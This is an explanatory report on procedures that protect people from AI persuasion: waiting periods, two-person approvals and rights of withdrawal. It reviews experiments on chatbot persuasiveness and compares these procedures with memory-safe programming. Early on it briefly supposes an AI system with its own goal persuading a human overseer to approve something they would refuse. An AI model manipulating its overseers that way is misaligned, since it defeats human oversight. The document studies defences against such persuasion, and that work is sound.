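# Procedures that protect people from AI persuasion: waiting periods, two-person rules, locks and required deliberation

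## What AI persuasion can do, and where a procedure can step in

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly chatbots that run on large language models, to change what people think or do. Political campaigns already use it to text voters. Charities could use it to raise money, and fraudsters can use it to persuade people to hand over their savings. The persuader may be a person who has an AI write the messages, or an AI system with its own goal, such as getting a human overseer to approve something they would otherwise refuse.

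One way to protect people is to make them harder to persuade, by teaching them the usual tricks or putting a warning on the screen. Another is to require a procedure before anyone can do what the persuader wants. Banks hold large transfers for a while, companies ask for two signatures on a payment, and parliaments read a bill several times before it becomes law. People designed these procedures with other people in mind, long before chatbots existed. It isn't clear that they still work against a persuader that replies in under a second and, at least in text, argues better than a debating champion.

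### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorts influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through threats or other incentives that a person cannot resist. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist.

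Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, or instilling a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Playing on someone's guilt can also be manipulative, even without any false statements.

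Some writers use "persuasion" only for the rational form. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes it as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The broader usage suits the study of procedures better, because the two forms are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Honest persuasion can also end badly, as when someone follows excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. A bank that requires a second signature doesn't have to judge whether each caller is manipulative, as it would if it tried to stop only manipulative callers.

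### Four steps from a message to an act

Suppose a retired woman gets a message that appears to come from her bank's fraud team, and she answers it (contact). She comes to believe that thieves have got into her account (change of belief). She decides to move her savings to a "safe account" the sender offers (decision). Then she sends the money (act). Most attempts at persuasion have these four steps, whether the persuader wants a payment, a password or a vote.

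A procedure can limit contact between the persuader and the person. A bank can refuse to let unverified senders into its messaging channel, and a chatbot's operator can cap how fast or how much the chatbot writes. Procedures can do very little about beliefs, which are left to education, warnings and counter-argument. They work much better between the decision and the act, where an institution can impose a waiting period, which is a required gap between asking for an act and its taking effect, or a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to approve the same act. The institution can also make the act impossible, for example with a savings account that cannot send money to a new payee, however certain its owner is that it should. The act that such a rule covers is called the protected act.

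The retired woman's case also shows the difference between spotting attacks and removing a class of them. If she learns the signs of fraud, such as urgency, a demand for secrecy or an unfamiliar number, she still has to spot it every time, while the sender is free to change the script. Even if she recognises 95% of such messages, which would be very good, she has about a 64% chance of falling for at least one if she gets twenty. Suppose instead that she and her husband hold the account jointly and the bank sends nothing to a new payee unless both approve. This rule guarantees that no one person can send the payment alone. Every attack that works by convincing only her then fails, however good the script, including scripts nobody has thought of yet. Memory-safe programming languages similarly rule out one kind of software bug.

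The guarantee is narrow. The woman may still believe the whole story. A persuader can get the money by convincing the husband too, or by finding an approved exception to the rule, such as one that lets a clerk waive the second approval when a customer says her husband is in hospital. But a bank can examine these few openings one by one, which is better than having to anticipate every possible lie.

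There is also evidence that people are bad at spotting falsehoods and manipulation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked the factual claims in their experimental conversations and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Labels also seem to help little, since the paper cites earlier work in which messages labelled as AI-written were no less persuasive. Warnings may do somewhat better if they come at the right moment. Earlier research reviewed in *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) found that people rarely detected the manipulative turns in a conversation, and that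 fewer complied after a just-in-time warning. But some people still comply after a warning, so a persuader who can try again can still succeed often.

### How far the AI moves people

Hackenburg works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Between October 2025 and May 2026, he and his colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, filing their analysis plans before they collected the data.

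In the first experiment, each participant rated her agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired her at random with an AI or a human persuader for a live text chat, and she was not told which. They chatted for a median of six turns and 14 minutes, and she rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, in percentage points (pp). The AI persuaders were leading commercial models instructed to argue by supplying information. The third experiment repeated the design with professional canvassers as the human persuaders.

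| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (pp) | The AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (Study 1) | 132 British crowd workers, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (Study 1) | 87 top performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (Study 1) | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
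| Professional canvassers (Study 3) | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and got about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and prizes for the best persuaders ran up to £1,000. The AI still moved people by about 13 percentage points, whichever human group it was compared with. Across the first two experiments, which included a round of coaching for the debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders had a larger estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

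Prior knowledge of the issue protected people only modestly. The AI's persuasive advantage over humans was 5.4 percentage points among participants who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Putting well-informed people in important positions is therefore unlikely to protect an institution much on its own.

People can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants talked with an AI (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) or with one of 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group did. People who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 points more than the control group, which was 14.7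 points more than the canvasser group. The AI got more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave. The median conversation took ten minutes.

The sum was only one pound, which the participants had just received, so the result doesn't show how often an AI could persuade people to give up their savings. It does show that the AI's lead extends beyond changing opinions.

### What is left months later

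In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their first three experiments rate their attitudes again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points right after the chat to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'.

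About four and a half months later, participants in the donation experiment received another £1 and again chose how much to give away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and only some of the original participants returned. Selective return probably doesn't explain the pattern, though, because return rates in the attitude experiments did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human.

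Earlier studies measured how much of the effect remained after one month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a month after people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of a separate experiment on voters before the 2024 US presidential election, said about a third remained after a month, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). These figures come from different models and topics, so they can't be combined into a single rate of decline. Roughly, though, more than half of the effect disappears within a month and most of the rest within a year.

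If the effect of a conversation fades, a person who has to wait before acting will, on average, be closer to her old opinion when the time comes. But the earliest of these measurements was taken after a month, so they don't show how much of the effect has faded by the next morning or after three days, which is about as long as many real waiting periods last. A bank that holds a payment overnight cannot assume that the customer will have changed her mind back by the next morning. The delay may still be useful because she talks to her daughter in the meantime, or because the bank investigates, but those are different mechanisms and need their own evidence.

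The fading also shows why procedures should guard actions. The AI's influence on giving had vanished by the second donation decision, but the charity already had the money from the first. An opinion that lasts two weeks can lead to a permanent transfer, signature or vote.

### Getting the act without changing the belief

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) presents evidence that the AI that changes minds best may not be the one that gets people to act. It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI, instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, talked with each participant about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and an email address, and agreeing to receive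 emails from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations averaged about seven minutes and, compared with a control group, raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The researchers then compared the different versions of the AI. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the increase in people's support for the petition was barely correlated with the number of signatures (0.05). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18. With so few data points, this kind of test can miss a moderate relationship, so these two results are not conclusive on their own.

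The stronger evidence is about what made each version work. Where participants reported learning more from the conversation, their attitudes changed more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. The corresponding correlations for signing were slightly below zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the AI choose freely among all the techniques, from making concrete plans to imagining later regret, raised it by 23.7 points. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it but had not acted on it.

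So a persuader can sometimes get someone to act without changing their beliefs. An employee who already thinks suppliers should be paid promptly can be led to approve a false invoice just by being given a reason to do it now. Safeguards that work on beliefs, such as a fact-check or a balanced briefing, may not help here, but requiring a second signature on the invoice works equally well whether or not the employee has been completely deceived. The researchers acknowledge that the petition experiments are limited because they paid participants to talk to the AI and because signing a petition takes little effort.

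### What "fast" means

Speed here means three things, and the most literal is the pace of the replies. In the first of the contests with human persuaders, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI began replying in less than a second, and its replies averaged 294 words, which take over a minute to read. Throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers per unit of time, seems to account for most of the AI's advantage, since its lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and pace.

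An AI can contact someone, change their belief, and get them to decide and act in one sitting of seven to 14 minutes. A human canvasser or con artist who needs several visits leaves gaps between them, in which the target sleeps, cools down and mentions the matter to someone. A single sitting has no such gaps, so an institution that wants them has to require them.

Live conversation makes AI persuasion stronger and harder to oversee. El-Sayed and colleagues note that an AI can adjust its approach to each reply, that over a long period of use it can persuade in steps too small to notice, and that there are far too many conversations for humans to review. In 2025 experiments, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

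The last kind of speed comes from talking to many people at once. A human persuader can hold only one conversation at a time, or a few. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reported that some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots that could talk with thousands of voters simultaneously. One vendor promised a reply within 30 seconds, in any language. At this scale, even a small failure rate in a defence matters more. A trick that works on one person in five hundred earns a human fraudster little, but it might be profitable when a chatbot can try it on thousands of people at once.

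### Contact is the step the experiments skip

All these measurements come from online survey participants who had agreed to take part, were paid around £12 an hour, and typed to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would never sign up for such a conversation might respond differently. Friends, or doctors writing to their own patients, might keep an advantage that strangers lack, and so might experienced salespeople and negotiators, whom nobody tested. Spoken and face-to-face conversation might also have different effects, although the researchers cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

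The experiments guarantee contact, one of the four steps, but outside the laboratory contact is hard to make. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political runs AI texting for Democratic campaigns, told CBS News that more than 3 million messages had led to over 35,000 conversations, about one for every 85 messages (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). KERA News gave a response rate of 5% to 10%, with 10% to 20% of those who responded going on to ten or more texts. Together, these rates mean that somewhere between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 people texted reach that point. Simon therefore thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

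*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), written after the midterms, makes the strongest sceptical case. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had moved many voters, the error should have gone the other way. He adds that OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations using its models described five, none of which had gained any traction with a real audience.

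This is some evidence about elections, but weaker than it looks. Advertisements are one-way messages, whereas in the experiments the AI's strength was in conversation, which only a few campaigns tried. Polls can also miss by four points for many other reasons, and the OpenAI report is from 2024, several generations of models ago. Still, Tadepalli is probably right that a campaign gains little from a very persuasive AI if hardly anyone answers it.

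A campaign has to persuade a great many people, but other persuaders need very few. Someone who wants a company's money needs to persuade only one clerk with access to the payment system, and answering messages from strangers is part of that clerk's job. The same goes for a help-desk worker who resets passwords, or an engineer whose job is to read what an AI system writes and approve its next actions. The persuader already has contact with people in these jobs, and so starts at the second step.

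## How memory-safe languages remove a kind of bug

A running program keeps its data in the computer's memory, which works like a long row of numbered boxes, each holding one byte, or roughly one letter of text. The program reserves a stretch of boxes when it needs them and releases them when it has finished. A memory bug is a mistake that makes the program read or write boxes it shouldn't be using. An attacker who can trigger one may be able to steal secrets or take over the machine. Programmers who work in C or C++, the languages behind most of today's operating systems, have to manage memory correctly by hand. Memory-safe languages, such as Java and Rust, do this for them.

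### Two ways to misuse memory

Suppose a login program in C stores a user's name in boxes 1 to 8 of memory and her access level in box 9, where 0 means an ordinary user and 1 means an administrator. The program copies in the name without checking its length. If an attacker sends eight letters followed by a byte with the value 1, that byte lands in box 9 and the program treats him as an administrator. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory reserved for incoming data.

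The other classic mistake is the use-after-free, in which one part of a program gives its boxes back while another part is still using them, so something else can fill them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a case in the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system on most web servers. When a computer opens a connection to the server with certain rarely used options, the kernel passes those options along without copying them, then frees their memory while another processor core may still be reading it. An attacker who gets his own data into the freed boxes before that core finishes can influence what the kernel does next. If he is too slow, the connection fails and he can try again. The mistake dates to Linux 4.4, released in 2016, and the repair took four lines of code.

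### How Rust rules them out

Rust records each buffer's length. Whenever a program accesses a numbered position in a buffer, Rust compares the number with the length and stops the program if the position doesn't exist. With this bounds check, the login program would crash on the ninth byte. An attacker could still take a service offline by repeatedly crashing it, but he wouldn't become an administrator.

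Rust guards against use-after-free with rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of memory. Each piece has exactly one owner, a variable in the program. When the owner goes out of use, Rust frees the memory automatically. An owner that hands its memory to another part of the program can't use that memory again. Other parts can also borrow the memory, on two conditions. First, either any number of borrowers may read it or a single borrower may change it. Second, no borrowing may outlast the owner. The Linux bug breaks the second condition because the kernel frees the options while another core is still reading them.

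The compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a program the computer can run, checks the ownership and borrowing rules before the program runs. If it can't confirm that the code obeys them, it produces no program. It therefore rejects some harmless code, which programmers have to rewrite in a form it can check.

According to Rao, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust*, Rust therefore promises that developers will avoid "undefined behaviour" as long as they don't use unsafe code directly. Undefined behaviour covers operations for which the language doesn't specify any result, including both bugs above. Unsafe code uses powers the compiler can't fully check, such as writing to a memory address the programmer has worked out herself. Such operations must sit inside a block marked "unsafe", or the program fails to compile (Cui, Mao and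 colleagues, 2024).

### Why patching and good habits weren't enough

Before memory-safe languages spread, companies relied on other defences, which Google's security team sorts into generations. They first fixed bugs after someone found them, then added protections that made bugs harder to exploit, and later searched for bugs with automated tools. These defences helped, but they don't stop programmers from writing new memory bugs, so companies have to keep dealing with them.

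Patching is also slow. The Linux developers repaired the kernel bug in mid-October 2026, but on 31 October two major Linux suppliers, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable. One researcher's scans had found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the feature that a working attack used.

AI has since made bugs much easier to find, but repairs lag far behind. Hackaday reported that Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and credited AI bug-hunting for the volume. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to collect 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May, 97 repairs had reached the projects' own code. Outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the candidates. About 91% of those were real, but they probably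 weren't a random sample.

Attackers can use the same tools. In October, OpenAI's automated search for bugs in the Linux kernel produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user account full control of the machine, at a cost of about $1,279 each. A defence that relies on attacks being difficult or expensive to build gets weaker as that price falls.

Companies also give programmers rules to follow, such as "check the length before you copy". The rule is correct and C programmers know it, but they have to apply it every time. The retired woman faces the same problem with fraudulent messages. ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed* reports on 805,663 attempts by developers to repair flaws in exercises on a training platform. A quarter of the attempts failed, even though the developers knew there was a flaw to repair. When the flaw concerned who may access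 what, some developers switched off the control they were supposed to apply. SecureFlag, the company behind the study, sells this training, and people may do better or worse in real work.

### What changed at Android

The best long-run evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Around 2019 the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages. That year, memory bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

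Google also reports that the number of memory bugs has fallen, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so their share did not shrink only because other bugs became more common. The figures end in 2025, before bugs found by AI raised the monthly totals, and those bugs could raise or lower the share.

Vander Stoep also compares vulnerability rates by language. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million lines. The ratio is about 5,000 to one, which Google cautiously reports as a more than thousandfold reduction.

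The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on a single bug. The upper end of a standard 95% interval is about 5.6 bugs, or 1.1 per million lines, which would still make the rate for C and C++ about 900 times higher. The comparison is also weaker because researchers and attackers have had decades to find bugs in the older code and only a few years with the Rust code, and because Google is judging its own decision. These problems could account for part of the gap, but hardly for a factor of several hundred.

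Android's total of memory bugs fell fast, even though most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, because these bugs sit mostly in new code. People gradually find and repair the old ones. If a bug survives 2.5 years on average, the fraction of today's bugs still there after t years is about e^(−t/2.5). After five years that is e^(−2), or 13.5%, so new code has about 7.4 times as many of these bugs per line as five-year-old code. A 2022 study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4.

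If a system has 100 hidden memory bugs that last 2.5 years on average, people remove about 40 a year. If programmers add 40 a year in new code, the total stays at 100. If all new code is memory-safe, programmers add no new memory bugs, and the total falls to 67 after one year, 30 after three and 13 or 14 after five, without anyone rewriting the old code. Google simulated a more gradual change, with a ten-year switch to memory-safe code and a codebase that doubled every six years. Memory bugs still fell sharply by the final year, although the amount of memory-unsafe code had grown.

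### What the guarantee leaves out

Rust's guarantee covers only memory. In any language, a programmer can forget to restrict the administrator's page to administrators, as Kobzol (2026) points out in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*. Such logic errors can be as serious as memory bugs. In Android's March 2026 update, a missing permission check and a logic error each scored 8.4 out of 10 for severity, the same as two kernel bugs that allowed writes outside the proper memory, according to Mynavi News' *Androidに緊急脆弱性を含む116件の脆弱性、アップデートを* (2026).

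Old code also remains in use. The modem in Google's Pixel phones, which handles the mobile connection, runs tens of megabytes of C and C++ code. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that Google replaced one component of this code with Rust for the Pixel 10. AI can speed up such rewrites. Google used it to rewrite giflib, an old C library for GIF images, but InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) notes that people still had to oversee the translation.

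About 4% of Android's Rust is unsafe code, which an operating system needs to interact with hardware and older C code. The one potential vulnerability in Google's count was in this unsafe code. It was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder (CVE-2025-48530). The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 8.1 and says it could have let an attacker run code on the phone remotely. Google fixed it before it reached a public release.

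Even in a released version, a second layer of protection would have stopped the attack. Android hands out memory through a component called Scudo, which puts "guard pages", stretches of memory that no program may touch, around large buffers. A write that runs off the end of a buffer hits a guard page and crashes the program before it can damage anything else. Vander Stoep writes that this made the bug impossible to exploit. But not every Android manufacturer was required to use Scudo, and the crash reports didn't clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the investigation.

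Memory-safe code also depends on the software that runs it. Java is memory-safe, but in November 2026 researchers published a buffer overflow in the software that runs Java programs. That software uses hand-written machine code to decode a common text format faster. Hackaday explains that when the input had a malformed ending, this code wrote 64 bytes where at most two belonged. Java rejected the input, but only after the extra bytes had been written. The attacker couldn't choose which bytes the decoder wrote, but the researchers still used the flaw to take full control of a server.

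Rust has similar trouble. Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI-powered scanner to find memory bugs in Rust's standard library, the ready-made code that nearly every Rust program uses. Some of the bugs allowed safe code to trigger undefined behaviour, because much of the library has unsafe code underneath. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces the bugs to unsafe code that wrongly relied on other code never stopping halfway, on user-supplied parts being correct, or on the operating system behaving as expected.

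Rust programmers have to mark unsafe blocks, though, so others know where to look for memory bugs, whereas in a large C program any line might be dangerous. Georgia Tech researchers built a tool that scanned 43,000 Rust packages for common mistakes in unsafe code and found 264 previously unknown memory bugs. Cook and colleagues describe a project to prove mathematically that the roughly 34,000 functions in Rust's standard library contain no undefined behaviour.

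### Five tests for a procedure

A rule that protects people from a persuader can fail in the same places as a programming language. Five questions help to find the weak spots:

1. Does the rule come with a stated guarantee?
2. Does something other than the targeted person's judgement enforce it?
3. Does it cover every path to the act?
4. Does it hold however skilled the attacker is?
5. Are exceptions few, marked and watched?

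A guarantee that something can never happen makes it possible to recognize a failure. In October 2026, a bug report showed that Rust's compiler accepted certain safe code that reads freed memory. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, explains that the flaw had been there for 11 years. Once somebody found it, nobody had to argue about whether the compiler was at fault, because Rust guarantees that safe code can't do this. A bank can check the rule "No payment reaches a new payee within 24 hours" in a similar way, by searching its records for a single counterexample. No event could show that the rule "Staff should be careful with unusual requests" had failed, because it doesn't guarantee any outcome.

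The second test rules out most training and many written policies. A company may require its clerks to phone a supplier before changing the supplier's bank details, but if a fraudster convinces the clerk, she may see no need to call. Payment software that rejects the new details until a colleague confirms them doesn't depend on what she believes. Login keys and time locks come closest to a compiler, because she can't bypass them however much she trusts the caller.

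A good rule is most often weaker than it looks because it leaves some routes uncovered, and protecting the others may only shift attacks to the open ones. Java's own checks worked, but the attack went through the fast decoder underneath them. If a bank delays transfers made in its app but not card payments or cash withdrawals, a persuader can tell the customer to use her card.

It matters more that a rule holds up against a skilled attacker now that AI supplies the skill. A bounds check blocks an out-of-range memory access however clever the input is. Security questions don't hold up, because a well-prepared caller can look up the answers. A 24-hour delay on a transfer does, in the narrow sense that no argument makes the money leave sooner. It doesn't stop a patient persuader from keeping the customer convinced until the next day.

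The Android figures show that a rule can have exceptions and still work very well. The 4% of code in unsafe blocks is small enough for people to review with extra care. Many institutions have an "urgent" route for payments that a manager wants to go out today. That route resembles an unsafe block if it carries one payment in a hundred and somebody examines each one, but if it carries a third of all payments and nobody checks them, it is closer to the old C code, where the mistake could be anywhere.

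A recent addition to Rust shows how the tests apply to a waiting period. Attackers sometimes publish a malicious version of a popular package and count on other projects picking it up within hours. TecAdmin's *Rust 1.100 Released* describes a new setting in Cargo, the tool that fetches such packages, which makes it skip any version younger than a set age, such as three days. The guarantee is clear and a machine enforces it. However, developers have to switch the setting on, and it doesn't cover every path because the command "cargo install" ignores it. A developer who urgently needs a new version can override the rule for a single update with an explicit command, which is a well-marked exception. Malicious code that goes unnoticed for three days still gets through. The Rust team says the setting reduces risk but isn't a complete defence.

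### Where the comparison is weak

A compiler applies the same check to the millionth line of code as to the first. Most procedures that protect people from persuasion rely on people to apply them, and people get tired, want to be helpful and trust their colleagues. The second person to approve a payment may sign without reading it, and a persuader can talk to her as well. Few human rules pass the second test as cleanly as a compiler does, because someone can usually let the act through. The protection then depends on whether the persuader can reach that person.

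Rust also mainly has to prevent accidents, because almost nobody writes a memory bug on purpose. The Rust project considers the 11-year-old flaw unlikely to cause accidental damage because exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. There are other such holes. On Linux, for example, a program written entirely in safe Rust can overwrite its own memory through a special file that the operating system provides. These gaps hardly matter when the programmer is trying to avoid mistakes. A persuaded person, by contrast, wants the payment to go through. She may look for a way around the rule, with an expert persuader coaching her, so a procedure has to withstand deliberate attempts to get past it, which Rust mostly doesn't face.

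Some of Android's gains don't carry over either. Memory bugs became rarer in old code because people found and permanently fixed them. A bank account without protection doesn't get safer with age, and each new persuader can try the same weakness again. So a bank that protects only new accounts shouldn't expect problems to fall as rapidly overall as they did at Google. Rust also saved Google work. Vander Stoep reports that the team reversed medium and large Rust changes about four times less often than C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. A payment delay gives honest customers no similar benefit, and their complaints push the bank to add exceptions.

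The main difference is that memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, have an exact definition, while it is much harder to say when a person has made a mistake by agreeing to something. Some of the people the AI persuaded to give in the donation experiment may have regretted it and others may have been glad, and the transaction doesn't show which. So no rule can guarantee that people will never make a payment they were wrongly talked into. A rule can only guarantee something about the act, such as that every payment above a certain size has two approvals. Such a rule will also stop some sensible payments, much as Rust's compiler rejects some harmless programs.

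## Waiting periods and rights of withdrawal for individuals

People use "cooling-off period" for two different rules. A waiting period makes people wait between asking for something and getting it, so a handgun buyer who pays on Monday may have to come back on Saturday to collect the gun. A right of withdrawal gives the buyer some days to undo a deal after making it, so a householder who signs for new windows on Monday can still cancel on Thursday. Both rules give a persuaded person a few days to think, but a buyer who then does nothing completes the purchase only under a right of withdrawal.

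The waiting period also does better on the five tests for a procedure. It guarantees that no shop hands over a handgun within five days of the request, even if the buyer is completely convinced. A right of withdrawal guarantees only that she may cancel, which doesn't help her if a good persuader has left her with no doubts.

After some waiting periods, the transaction goes ahead automatically unless the person objects. Her money is safe until then, but she keeps it only if she changes her mind.

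### Why so few buyers cancel

Lawmakers created rights of withdrawal mainly to counter high-pressure selling. Door-to-door sellers of encyclopedias and vacuum cleaners would stay in a customer's living room until she signed something to make them leave. Britain passed a cancellation law in 1964, and several US states soon copied it. Since 1974, a rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has given Americans three business days to cancel most purchases they make at home. US Senator Frank Moss told the FTC that high-pressure tactics would become pointless once a purchase had to make as much sense after reflection as during the sales pitch.

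For home loans, Congress came close to choosing a waiting period instead. The House of Representatives voted in 1968 to make lenders disclose a loan's terms at least three days before a borrower pledged her home as security (Sovern, 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*). Negotiators for the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel within three business days after signing. In their report, they gave no reason for the change.

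To find out whether buyers use these rights, Jeff Sovern, a law professor at St. John's University, had research assistants call 1,875 businesses in 2010 that probably had to offer a right to cancel. Two hundred answered, of which 175 were home improvement contractors and 25 were gyms, and 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right. Of those 155, 35% said no customer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said a tenth or more of their customers cancelled.

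Older surveys also suggest that buyers rarely use the right to cancel. In 1981 researchers working for the FTC interviewed more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something from a seller at home, at a "product party" or at work. None had used the right to cancel. In a companion survey, executives of door-to-door companies estimated that customers cancelled about 0.3% of contracts within three days.

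One explanation for these low numbers is that most buyers were happy. In the 1981 consumer survey, only 28 people said they were less than very satisfied with their purchase. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that the rules may have pushed sellers towards better deals, though they may equally be doing no good. Nine in ten businesses refused to take part in his survey, and those that answered were probably the more honest ones. Customers of pushier firms may cancel more often.

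Still, the few unhappy buyers in 1981 mostly did nothing either. Some said that acting would be too much trouble or wouldn't help, and about a quarter didn't want to offend the salesperson. About 82% of buyers also received their goods after the three days had run out, so most had nothing to be unhappy about while they could still cancel. Sovern similarly said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) that people often realise too late that they want out. The European Union's 2011 consumer rights directive addresses this by giving buyers 14 days to cancel most purchases made online, by phone or on the doorstep, counted from delivery for goods. That probably helps someone with a disappointing vacuum cleaner more than someone with a bad investment or training course, whose faults may take months to appear.

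Sovern also offers a psychological explanation. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a coffee mug and others a candy bar, then offered to swap. About nine in ten kept what they had, although nobody had chosen it. People also tend to ignore evidence that a decision they have made was wrong, and they overestimate how likely they are to cancel later. A seller can therefore use the right of withdrawal as a sales argument. Telling a buyer she can always cancel lowers her resistance to signing, and by the time she could cancel, she has started to think of the purchase as hers.

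Telling buyers aloud about their right to cancel helps somewhat. Among businesses that gave only the written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned the right in conversation. One contractor told the interviewers that he tried not to bring it up because doing so might give a customer the idea of cancelling. A chatbot selling on commission would have the same incentive not to mention it.

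A stronger remedy is to reverse the default, so that the sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, proposed this in a 1970 model law, under which a consumer owed nothing on a deal made away from the seller's premises until she had affirmed it in writing. *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, by Paul Harrison of Deakin University in Australia, reports some evidence from his research team on how much defaults matter. Buyers given a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. But asking gives the seller another chance to persuade, so someone else should do it.

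A buyer who cancels still has to get her money back from the seller. A contractor with an office and a reputation will usually refund it, but a fraudster who used a chatbot to sell a fake investment will have closed the account, which makes the right to cancel worthless. A waiting period before payment protects her in both cases, because she still has her money if she changes her mind.

### What a wait can do

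Time can help a persuaded person in three ways. Her emotions can settle, the effect of the persuader's arguments can fade, and she can get new information or hear from someone else. A wait doesn't guarantee any of these, and they take different amounts of time.

Strong emotions often pass within hours or days. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, cite research that found a 10% rise in domestic violence after the local American football team unexpectedly lost. Such anger fades within a few days. A demand for money "within the hour" works partly by causing alarm, which also fades, so even a short wait can weaken it.

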